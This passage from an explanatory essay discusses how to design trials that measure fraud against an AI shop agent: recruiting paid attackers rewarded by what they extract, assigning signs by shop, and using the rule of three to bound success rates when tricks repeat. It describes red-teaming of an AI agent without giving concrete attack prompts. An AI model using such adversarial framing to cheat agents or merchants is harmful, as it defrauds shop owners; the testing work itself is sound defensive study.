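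Colleagues talk to one another, so it would make sense to assign signs to whole shops instead of individual customers. The signs shouldn't change every week either, because people who have read an invitation to attack the shop won't forget it when the sign comes down. The trial would therefore need a good number of shops. The seven machines Andon Labs had in August 2025 would allow only two or three for each sign.

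Organisers could pay some people to attack the agent and let them keep part of whatever they obtained, so that their reward would grow with the shop's loss, as a thief's does. Hiring people who know about retail fraud as well as people who know about AI would help. The attackers should work through private chats, and the organisers should limit how much each person can take.

A trial with paid attackers would measure how often determined fraudsters succeed and the average loss they cause. It couldn't measure how often customers attempt fraud, because the organisers would have decided how many attackers to hire. The attempt rate has to come from the logs of shops with ordinary customers. An estimate of a public shop's losses would therefore combine results from two trials, so no single group of customers would need to represent everyone.

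### What 90 failed attempts would prove

Suppose 90 paid attackers each try once to cheat the agent, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be about 3.3%. If it were, the chance of 90 failures in a row would be roughly one in twenty:

(1 − 0.033)^90 ≈ 5%

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, known as the rule of three. When something hasn't happened in a number of independent attempts, they divide three by that number to get the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

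3 ÷ 90 ≈ 3.3%

Even a 3.3% success rate for fraud can matter in a busy shop. If a shop has 10,000 contacts a year and 1% come from fraudsters, it would face 100 attempts. About 3.3 would succeed, and at $200 each the shop would lose around $670 a year.

The rule also assumes independent attempts, so copied tricks weaken it. Imagine that the 90 attackers use only nine different tricks, with ten people trying each, and that the agent always responds to a given trick in the same way. The organisers have then run nine independent tests. The highest plausible success rate for a new trick is no longer 3.3% but about 28%, because:

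(1 − 0.28)^9 ≈ 5%

Real agents vary their answers, so repeating a trick adds some information, and the correct figure would lie between these two. An office with three attempts a day would reach 90 in a month. If the staff read one another's chats, collecting 90 really different attempts could take far longer.
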